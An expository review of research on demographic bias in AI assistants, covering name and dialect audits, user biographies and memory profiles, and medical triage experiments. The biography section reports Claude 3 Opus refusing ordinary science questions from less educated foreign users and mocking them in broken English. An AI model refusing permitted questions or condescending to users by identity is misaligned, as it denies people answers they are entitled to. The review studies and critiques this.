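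This newer test is narrower than the original. It covers only gender, and the name comes from the conversation instead of a stored profile. OpenAI selected the requests because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, so the test can show whether a known problem has returned, but a newer model with different weaknesses could still score well. To estimate the rate in normal use, OpenAI divides the result by ten because it considers the requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. That ratio also comes from an older model and may not hold for GPT-5.5.

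### Situated Interaction Auditing

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) generalized OpenAI's approach into a framework called Situated Interaction Auditing. They treat the OpenAI study as one example, an audit that varies a single kind of cue. They want to make studies comparable, because researchers have used different cues and measures and have often reached conflicting results.

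The framework divides identity cues into three types. The first is implicit markers, which are details such as a name or neighbourhood from which a model can infer something about the user. They usually signal several traits at once. In Chile, for example, the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class. The second is writing style and dialect, which every user provides even if they say nothing about themselves. The third is stated identity, as when a user writes "I was diagnosed with depression". Abeliuk and colleagues expect stated identity to have stronger and more consistent effects because it leaves the model less to infer. They also note that an assistant's memory can contain all three types.

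Five principles govern the design of an audit:

1. The requests must ask for the same thing, so that only the cue differs.
2. The cues should be ones that occur in real use, since an exaggerated cue can distort the result.
3. Researchers should test cues both separately and in combination.
4. The conversations should resemble real ones and, where feasible, run over several turns.
5. The audit should measure several outcomes, because worse treatment may show up in tone or detail instead of a single decision.

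OpenAI's study does well on the first two principles, since it replayed real requests word for word under ordinary names. It also combined gender with race, but it did not combine names with other kinds of cues in the same profile, and it stopped after one answer.

The first two principles can also conflict. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, and an audit that fixes the wording removes that difference. In a test of dialect, the wording itself signals the user's background, so two requests can match only in meaning. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how outside examiners can use software such as Multi-VALUE to rewrite a request with the grammar of another English dialect. An audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, found that it was more likely to give low-quality answers to requests in minoritized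 dialects, and that typing errors made the problem worse. The software mainly changes grammar, so it misses much of a dialect's vocabulary.

Abeliuk and colleagues sort outcomes into five groups:

- lexical quality, such as the variety of words and the complexity of sentences
- stance and framing, such as how positive or cautious an answer is
- content coverage, meaning what the answer includes or leaves out
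- factual consistency, meaning whether stated facts change with the user
- scalar outcomes, such as a recommended salary

They advise researchers to choose their measures in advance. Otherwise, researchers could try many measures and report only those that happened to show a difference.

### The test with Chilean names

To try the framework, the researchers tested how names that signal gender and social class affect advice in Spanish. They combined 30 high-status and 29 low-status surnames with male and female first names to make 118 profiles. Another 20 profiles used names that signal gender but not class. Each message gave the user's name and then asked for practical advice in one of nine domains. The models were GPT-4o mini and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B.

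On average, names made little difference, and most of the effects were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.48 standard deviations more positive for users with high-status names than for users with low-status names. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random answer to a high-status name would be more positive than a random answer to a low-status name about 63% of the time. Users with low-status names got both cautious phrases, such as "perhaps", and emphatic phrases more often. Abeliuk and colleagues read this combination as patronizing, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

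A more positive tone does not necessarily mean better advice, so helpfulness is the more relevant measure. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the employment advice for high-status names as more helpful, by 0.26 standard deviations. In the breakdown by gender, this difference appeared only among women. The advice for high-status names also used more words about networks and action, while the advice for low-status names relied on warm but general words such as "exceptional". The model's ratings are a rough measure of helpfulness. Their correlation with human ratings was only 0.42 on the 198 answers that people also rated, and four of the five human raters were members of the research team.

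Of the other two models, Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward low-status names, by 0.37 standard deviations, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. A company that switches models could therefore unknowingly reverse which users get warmer answers.

Some of these results may be due to chance. The researchers applied at least ten measures in nine domains to three models, which makes about 270 comparisons for social class alone. At the usual 5% level, 13 or 14 of them would look significant even if names had no effect, and the researchers did not correct for this across domains and models. The opposite differences in tone are less likely to be due to chance, since both were significant at the much stricter 0.1% level in the same domain. There is reasonably good evidence that class-coded names can change the tone of employment advice, but only weak evidence that they make the advice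 less useful.

The test used one country's names, single answers and only the first type of cue, so it does not show how the three types compare. It also cannot show where the differences came from, because Abeliuk and colleagues had access only to finished models. They list the cause as an open problem. OpenAI could trace the stereotypes to an early stage of training because it had kept the earlier versions.

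## Experiments that gave the model a user's education, origin or background

A first name reveals little about how long someone went to school or whether English is their first language, so researchers have tested traits like these by giving the model a description of the user. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed short biographies before exam questions and checked whether the models still answered correctly. Their paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026.

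### Biographies before exam questions

Differences in the salary or career advice a model gives two users can be hard to judge, because such advice has no agreed right answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B a biography, a question and an instruction to pick one answer. As a control, they also asked every question without a biography.

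The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Dr. Sharon Williams was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Dr. Anika Patel was an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English was "not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei came from a Russian village with "not much school there".

On TruthfulQA, all three models got significantly fewer questions right for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy clearly fell for less educated users, Llama 3's fell significantly only for the less educated non-native speaker and only by a lenient standard, and GPT-4's did not change significantly. The university's own article, MIT News' *Study* (2026), went further than these results and reported significant drops for all three models on both tests. GPT-4's accuracy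 on SciQ did fall by two or three percentage points in a separate experiment with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

To isolate the effect of education, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language. The models then answered these percentages of questions correctly:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
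|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Low education and Iranian nationality had a strong combined effect on Claude's performance. On SciQ, low education lowered Claude's score by 2.4 points for the American user and 25.5 points for the Iranian user, but being Iranian did not lower the score for a highly educated user. The combination therefore accounts for a loss of about 23 points that neither trait produced alone. A test that varied only education among Americans, or only nationality among highly educated users, would have missed nearly all of this loss.

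The other two models show no such pattern. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Llama 3 did much worse on SciQ with all four biographies, and its score for the highly educated American was almost as low as for the less educated Iranian. On TruthfulQA, it did better with every biography than without one. Llama 3 seems to have reacted more to the presence of a biography than to the person described.

Claude also refused more often when users were both less educated and foreign. It declined to answer 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% without a biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse these users more often than the control. When asked which type of bomb releases a larger share of its energy as heat, Claude correctly answered that it was nuclear if there was no biography, but told a less educated Russian user that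 it was not comfortable discussing bombs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. The Russian user would have seen a polite refusal, with no sign that other people got an answer. Refusals count as failures to answer correctly, so they explain part of Claude's lower accuracy.

The researchers read Claude's responses and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. MIT News describes the 43.7% as a share of refusals, which would make it a much smaller share of all responses. But some of the published examples are correct answers rather than refusals, written in imitation broken English, such as "A bar graph, Alexei. Bar graph is right answer." Users can recognize mockery more easily than a wrong answer to a science question.

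No operator had asked for these differences, so they came from training. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may reward ones that confirm their own misconceptions. They also suggest that training may teach models to withhold an answer rather than risk misleading someone. They did not test either explanation.

The experiment's main weakness is that a single biography represents each group in the table. Even a thousand questions can only measure precisely how Claude reacts to that text, not to less educated Iranians in general. With two other biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude's SciQ accuracy was about 80% instead of 69%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies written by a language model contain stereotypes, which may exaggerate the results, and that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

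### Newer models and non-standard English

Newer versions have replaced all three models, so these scores do not describe the assistants people use now. The closest tests on 2026 models change how the user writes without telling the model who the user is.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite test questions in beginner-level English, with features typical of speakers of eight other languages. GPT-5.2 got 85.7% of general-knowledge questions right in standard English. Its scores on the rewritten questions ranged from 68.8% for the Arabic-speaker version to 73.7% for the French-speaker version. Severe typing errors lowered these scores by a further three to six points.

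Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller effect in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in several styles, with instructions to keep every clinical fact. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% correctly in the plain, slightly vague style of someone with low literacy, and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only significant difference between any two styles.

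The rewriting methods may explain much of this difference. Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level of English partly to make any loss as visible as possible, and very simple wording can remove a technical term that the answer depends on. Jin and colleagues tried to keep the information needed to answer. Their result suggests that informal wording alone does little harm on multiple-choice questions if the content is intact.

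Open-ended writing may be more sensitive. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on about 191,000 versions of real writing requests. The models mirrored users' vocabulary and rhetorical style but not their spelling mistakes, and they gave substantially worse answers to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent. Mirroring could explain why Claude 3 Opus answered Alexei in broken English, since his biography was written that way.

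People with weak English are worse off in these experiments whatever the cause, which resembles disparate impact. But the model may simply have understood their questions less well. The results do not show whether a current model would answer a clearly worded question worse because its memory describes the user as a school dropout.

### User profiles and emotional reasoning

A profile in the system prompt is closer to how assistants use memory than a biography typed before a question. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave such profiles to 15 models and then asked them questions from a psychological test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. The model has to choose whether he most likely feels pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt, and the correct answer is joy. The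 user's profile should not affect the answer, because the question is about Kevin.

The Amazon researchers checked this assumption with human annotators. They removed nine of the 42 questions because, for each, at least a fifth of the annotators' judgments were that people from different backgrounds might answer differently. They also wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. One historian, for example, was either a wealthy professor with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university or a part-time teacher at three community colleges who sold blood plasma to pay for library loans.

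Adding a profile significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Llama 3.2 90B fell from 84.8% to 64.9% and 62.2%, respectively. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B improved from 63.6% to about 70% with both. Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users than for disadvantaged users, and Qwen2.5 7B was significantly more accurate for disadvantaged users.

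The count of 11 models includes some very small changes, such as a drop of less than half a percentage point in Phi-4-mini's accuracy. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku is also doubtful. Its score without a profile was 69.05%, which matches 29 correct answers out of 42 but is impossible on a test with 33 questions.

Discrimination here means a gap in accuracy between the advantaged and disadvantaged profiles, not a fall in accuracy for everyone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gap was 2.7 points, or less than one question out of 33, while even the advantaged profiles lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick give stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because their gaps were about five points, larger than the drop from an advantaged profile. Extra text of any kind can also distract a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy dropped from 69% to 44% when the researchers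 put unrelated conversations before the questions.

To find out which groups got less accurate answers, Fang and colleagues made 81 more profiles by combining three options each for age, gender, religion and race. No group did worse in every model. Several models were less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users, by about six points in Mistral Large 2 and two in Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched off. Accuracy for users over 65 fell by almost five points in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 but rose by three in Mistral Large 2. For non-binary users, it rose by about two points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fell by three in Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on.

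A separate test used first-person requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation, and scored the model's choice against an expert ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women than for men. This was the largest demographic effect in either test, and it shrank by about two-thirds when the model reasoned before answering.

The researchers also tested education, disability and income on three of the models. Replacing "I hold a bachelor's degree or above" with "I dropped out of high school" made no significant difference, and neither did changing the other two traits. With only ten profiles per comparison, the test could have missed small effects. It would probably have detected a loss as large as the one Claude 3 Opus showed for the less educated Iranian user, but none of its profiles combined low education with foreign origin or broken English.

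Fang and colleagues propose that developers run a similar check before they add memory to a product. The developer collects questions whose correct answers do not depend on the user, asks the model each question with profiles of users from different groups, in the format the product will use, and checks whether accuracy differs between groups. The researchers suggest the same method could work for medical triage or educational advice.

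This proposal is practical because the operator can run the check without access to the model's training. The researchers also tested retrieving only the three most relevant sentences from each profile, as some memory systems do. The gap remained in two of three models, so filtering for relevance does not replace the check. The researchers do not say how large a gap should stop a launch, and a product could pass on exam-style questions and still give unequal advice where no answer is clearly right.

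They also tried to reduce the problem by fine-tuning two small models on about 500 examples that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the user's profile. In Gemma 2 2B, a 5.5-point gap in favour of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favour of disadvantaged ones, and in Qwen3 1.7B the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Political views in memory and custom instructions

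Karadal and Keküllüoğlu ran their experiment with political statements on ChatGPT itself, so it tested features that real users have. It also compared custom instructions and memory as ways for a stored view to reach the model. Entering the statements as custom instructions was easy, but ChatGPT did not save them to memory even after ten repetitions, so the researchers discussed each topic until it did. When 20 messages opposing diversity programmes still produced no memory for the Republican-leaning account, they told ChatGPT to remember the view.

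To compare the answers, they used Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of distinct words in two answers, then

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of words the answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The memory and custom-instruction versions had an average similarity of 0.30 for the Democratic-leaning user and 0.23 for the Republican-leaning one. Answers given without any political information were closer to the Democratic-leaning answers, at 0.31 and 0.32, than to the Republican-leaning ones, at 0.25 and 0.26.

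The researchers read the answers and found no consistent difference between those based on memory and those based on custom instructions. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended church programmes and secure borders to the user with Republican-leaning views in custom instructions, and individual responsibility and volunteering when the same views were in memory.

These figures mostly compare single answers. When the researchers repeated a question on another day, the same account got largely different news stories, so the gap between 0.23 and 0.30 could be chance. The two methods also gave the model different text. ChatGPT's memory of the view that abortion should be legal was three sentences long and included opinions on sex education from the discussion. The experiment also doesn't show that either group got worse answers.

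### The same identity, signalled in different ways

Most of these experiments told the model who the user was in only one way and drew conclusions about a group from the results. Two papers that first appeared in January 2026 challenge that inference. Both signal the same identity in several ways and find that the conclusion depends on the signal.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice in cases where race and gender should make no difference. They signalled the user's identity through a name in a memory entry, a memory entry that stated it, such as "User is a Black male", or an earlier conversation by a real person from that demographic group. For race,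 they also translated the request into African American Vernacular English.

For each request *x*, they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

*d*(*x*) = (average answer with the cue) − (average answer without it).

They then measured how closely these shifts matched across requests, using correlations in which 1 means a perfect match. The correlation averaged about 0.66 when the same racial group was signalled in different ways, and was about 0.98 between Black and White users whose race was signalled in the same way. The pattern of the model's answers therefore depended more on how the user's race was signalled than on which race it was.

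The two groups could get unequal answers even with a correlation of 0.98. If a model recommended exactly $10,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for the two groups, in nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender cues also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations.

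They then measured how often relying on a single cue would mislead an examiner. A single cue indicated a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations disagreed with the majority most often, but they are not necessarily wrong. Three of the cue sources were lists of names that gave nearly identical results, so the majority may lean towards what names show.

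Weeber and colleagues cover more traits and tasks but leave out dialect. They collected 10.5 million responses to 1,666 questions. Which groups differed depended on the cue used to signal a user's trait. Real conversation histories produced significant differences in nine combinations of task and trait, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. On some tasks, Black users scored higher than White users when the cue was a conversation history and lower when it was an explicit statement.

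Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, but these measure something different from Tonneau and colleagues' 0.66. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, so their figures also reflect the fact that a surgeon's recommended salary will exceed a cashier's whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer given without a cue, which leaves only the cue's effect.

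### Why the cues disagree

One reason is that models often do not recognize the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, about 10% from dialect, 9% to 36% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations.

Cues to a user's background also carry other information. A dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. The reading level of the text helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and advice.

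Neplenbroek and colleagues separated topic from identity more directly. They compared the salaries that Google's Gemma 3 recommended for pairs of users who asked the same questions after earlier conversations. Belonging to the same group made almost no difference to how close the two salaries were. When the earlier conversations were on different topics, the salaries differed by an average of $1,677 for users from the same group and $1,681 for users from different groups. When the topic was the same, the differences were $1,483 and $1,508.

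A model that responds to conversation topics can still disadvantage a group. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, and conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this helped only with political questions. Such an instruction may do little when the model is responding to what the user talked about.

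### What this means for the earlier results

The objection most weakens general claims about how a model treats a group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues showed that Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers after certain user biographies, but those biographies combined a low level of education with dialect, rural hobbies and sometimes broken English. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from simply stating that the user had left school early, although they used other models and questions. The Poole-Dayan result is therefore weak evidence that assistants in general give less accurate answers to people with little schooling. It is still good evidence that a description of the user can sharply reduce accuracy on questions where the user's background is irrelevant.

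The same doubt applies to the film recommendations in Yan and colleagues' experiment, because the conversations were artificial. Kearney and colleagues' finding that conversation history changes advice is less open to it, because assistants do receive real conversations, but the change may reflect the topics discussed more than the user's identity.

Findings about names apply to any assistant that gives the model the user's name, as ChatGPT does. The low rate of harmful stereotypes that OpenAI found is therefore evidence about names, but not about dialect or a stated identity. Users rarely type the pronouns from Born and colleagues' salary experiment in questions about themselves, but stored memories can contain them, so the result is still relevant to assistants with memory.

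Profiles in memory are also a realistic cue, so the gaps that Fang and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick are harder to dismiss. But the profiles in their study were unusually detailed and extreme, and the ordinary preferences and projects that make up most of ChatGPT's saved memories would probably have a smaller effect. Testing with an explicit memory entry about race is fair for ChatGPT but unrealistic for Claude with its default settings.

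Tonneau and colleagues recommend that examiners use several cues that occur in real conversations and report the result for each one, because effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. For an assistant with memory, the most relevant cue is the text its memory system writes about users. The company that runs the assistant can test that text directly, but outsiders would have to imitate it or work with real users' accounts.

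## Patient details on medical intake forms

Most of the experiments described so far used questions whose right answer did not depend on who was asking. In medicine, a patient's age, sex or medical history can change the right answer, for example when choosing a drug dose. An intake form may ask for these details and also about insurance, work or housing, which usually have little to do with the diagnosis.

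OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It invites users to upload medical records and health app data, Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Other services use questionnaires to decide how urgently a patient needs care. Germany's on-call medical service asks about symptoms, existing conditions and medication, and it records many answers, including age, only in broad ranges, according to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*. An operator that passes such a form to a language model decides which details can influence the advice. Operators can also use intake questions to exclude people outright, as a leasing chatbot did with tenants who had housing vouchers.

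### Identical emergency cases with different patient labels

The largest experiment on patient labels is *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases (half real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget), each in 32 versions. One version was a control, and the others kept the symptoms but changed the patient's race, gender, sexuality, income or housing. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health evaluation.

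UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluation for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* puts the excess in mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at roughly six- to sevenfold. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

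Accounts of the study differ on how often the models changed their decisions. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, says they did so "occasionally", while UCSF says they often did.

Several of the differences gave disadvantaged groups more care, but extra care can harm patients. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral can delay the diagnosis of a physical illness. UCSF reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. The differences appeared in all nine models, so training is the likely source. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

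### How tone and typing style change the advice

Patients also reveal something about themselves in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited about 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts. Some came from a set of cancer cases and the rest from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colorful", or added typing errors and stray spaces. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered each version.

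To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers subtracted the models' ordinary random variation:

effect of an edit = P(advice changes after the edit) − P(advice changes when the original is rerun).

They applied the same subtraction to errors in which a model advised less care than a doctor had. The results below are in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

| Edit to the message | Any change in advice on managing at home | Wrongly advised to manage at home | Wrongly not advised to see a clinician |
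|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The researchers tested for bias against women by comparing female and male patients directly. The gender-swap figures do not show such a bias, because the edit turned men into women and women into men. After most edits, the models wrongly failed to send female patients to a clinician more often than male patients. When the message contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

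The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The advice differed between patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. Deleting the gender field from a form might therefore not remove the difference, which is a problem for proposals to withhold identity from assistants.

In simulated conversations between patients and the models, every edit lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points, even when it changed only capital letters. Gourabathina and colleagues mainly took their results as a sign that the models were brittle. As in the tests of non-standard English, brittleness can still burden some groups more, because people with limited English or little experience with computers are more likely to send messages with errors.

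The size of these effects is uncertain. The smallest Llama model made the gender and tone edits to the messages and classified all the answers, so its mistakes could have affected both steps. The colorful versions were also 10 to 15% longer than the originals. All four models are now old.

### Tests on newer models

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on 56 cases of patients in pain. Each case had eight versions, combining four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. Either an explicit label or a name indicated the patient's identity. The main study made 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The few differences that passed a less strict test applied to each model separately favoured Black patients.

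Their study also shows how easily an examiner could mistake noise for bias. The model Ministral 3 changed its pain rating 35% of the time when they sent it the same prompt twice, but only about 5% of the time when they changed the patient's identity and held the model's random choices fixed. Another model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but the whole gap came from one name, Greg Baker. The other White male name, Todd Walsh, got ordinary ratings.

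These results are strong for pain ratings, where the tests ruled out any difference larger than one point on a ten-point scale. They are weaker for opioids, where the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in the six cases they wrote themselves. The models gave short, structured answers, and the proprietary ones were smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A patient's choice of assistant may matter more than their race here. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

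Other medical tasks give less reassuring results. Young and Matthews's earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), found that swapping the patient's gender changed the urgency score, in either direction, in 9.9% to 43.8% of emergency cases, depending on the model. *EQUITRIAGE* also cites a study of more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital that measured the direction of the change. In that study, a model gave the same case a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female.

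*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing an intake form. The researchers added one line to a child's emergency record, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured", and asked ten open models for an urgency level from 1 to 5. They instructed the models to ignore race, insurance, housing and a dozen other details. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its answer in 16% of cases. A version the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so in 5%. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model's answers more consistent.

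Those percentages compare records with and without an extra line. They therefore include changes after neutral lines such as "stable permanent housing", and measure distraction as well as discrimination.

### The same chest pain at 24 and at 68

Suppose a person tells a health assistant that they have had a dull ache in the chest since morning. The assistant can recommend the emergency department or a prompt appointment with a doctor. A simple rule is to recommend the emergency department when

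*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the symptom is dangerous, *H* is the harm that immediate care would prevent compared with waiting for the appointment, and *C* is the cost of an unnecessary emergency visit.

Age changes *p* because heart attacks are far more common at 68 than at 24. The HEART score, a checklist that emergency doctors use for chest pain, counts age as one of its five items. If *p* is 10% for the older patient and 0.5% for the younger one (both invented figures), and *H* is 50 times *C*, then the left side of the rule is five times *C* for the older patient and a quarter of *C* for the younger one. The correct advice therefore differs, even though both patients typed the same sentence.

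That justifies adjusting for age, but not by an arbitrary amount. A 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues, which Young and Matthews summarize, compared models' priorities with patients' outcomes. Mentioning age, homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. A model can thus misuse a medically relevant trait, for instance by dismissing a younger patient whose other symptoms point to a heart attack.

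### The same chest pain with and without a home

If the age stays at 68 and only the housing field changes, from a rented flat to a shelter, the ache feels the same and has the same cause. Homelessness is associated with more heart disease, which could raise *p* somewhat. Homelessness could also raise *H*, because a person without a regular doctor may not get the appointment. Neither reason supports less urgent advice. If the assistant tells the person in the shelter to wait but sends the tenant to hospital, a stereotype is a more likely explanation than medical evidence.

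Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, ran a similar experiment with a different complaint, a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea. Gemini 3.5 Flash referred 73% of patients in public housing to the emergency department, compared with 23% of those who said they lived in one of the city's nicer postcodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred every uninsured patient and 63% of those with private insurance. Each figure is based on 30 answers, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

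Gemini's severity rating stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 in all these versions, so its estimate of *p* in the rule above apparently did not change. Wong suggests that the models assume poorer patients cannot get follow-up care, which would raise *H*.

Gemini made the same kind of adjustment when the only clue was a US postcode. It sent 75% of patients from poor areas to the emergency department and 64% of those from rich areas, and the gap was in the same direction in all six pairs of postcodes. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect. None of Gemini's explanations mentioned income, cost or location, so a patient could not have learned the reason from the answer. Telling Gemini to ignore where patients live roughly halved the gap.

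Wong takes seriously the argument that the adjustment is good medicine. In the United States, emergency departments must treat people who cannot pay, and advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who cannot get an appointment. But a postcode describes an area, and a resident may have excellent insurance. The headache called for urgent assessment whoever had it. If so, Gemini gave the worse advice to the wealthy patients it did not send to hospital.

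### Who should decide which details count

Clinicians should decide whether, and by how much, age affects chest-pain advice, and they can do so in a guideline before the product reaches patients. A software developer's list of forbidden details is a poor substitute. Aljohani and colleagues told their models to disregard previous hospital stays, yet one of the lines they added described a stay within the past 30 days for a related complaint, which a doctor might well want to know about. The researchers themselves write that factors such as race, insurance and housing should not affect urgency unless they alter clinical severity.

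An assistant can ask patients whether they can see a doctor tomorrow, since they know best, and tell them if the answer changes its advice. Patients can then correct a wrong assumption, and the operator has less reason to pass the form's housing field to the model.

Asking also allows a better test. An examiner can write two versions of the chest-pain message that differ only in the patient's housing, with both patients saying they can see a doctor the next morning. If the difference in advice disappears, access to care probably explained it. If it remains, the model is reacting to homelessness itself, and the operator would need medical evidence to justify the difference.

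For age, the better comparison uses outcomes. For each group *g*, an examiner can calculate

*M*(*g*) = P(assistant advises waiting | patient needed emergency care, group *g*),

which is the share of real emergencies that the assistant misses. An adjustment for age that follows medical risk should not leave one age group with a much higher miss rate. A group stereotype that leads a model to dismiss real symptoms would raise that group's rate.

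The records must show who needed care, but many do not. Aljohani and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm that treated past health spending as a measure of illness. It underestimated how sick Black patients were because hospitals had spent less on them. Nurses' past triage decisions can contain similar disparities. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* reports that good outcome data are also scarce for remote triage tools, and that evaluations rarely compare the tools' accuracy with another method.

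### Equal answers that are wrong

Equal treatment is a fair standard only for traits that do not change the risk. An assistant that told both the 24-year-old and the 68-year-old to see a doctor within two days would show no difference in a matched-pair test, but it would miss far more heart attacks among older users.

When a trait should make no difference to medical advice, an assistant can treat patients equally and still advise them badly. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases in 16 versions each, varying the patient's race, sex and access to care. None of these had a significant effect on the advice. But in 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies (52%), the assistant told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

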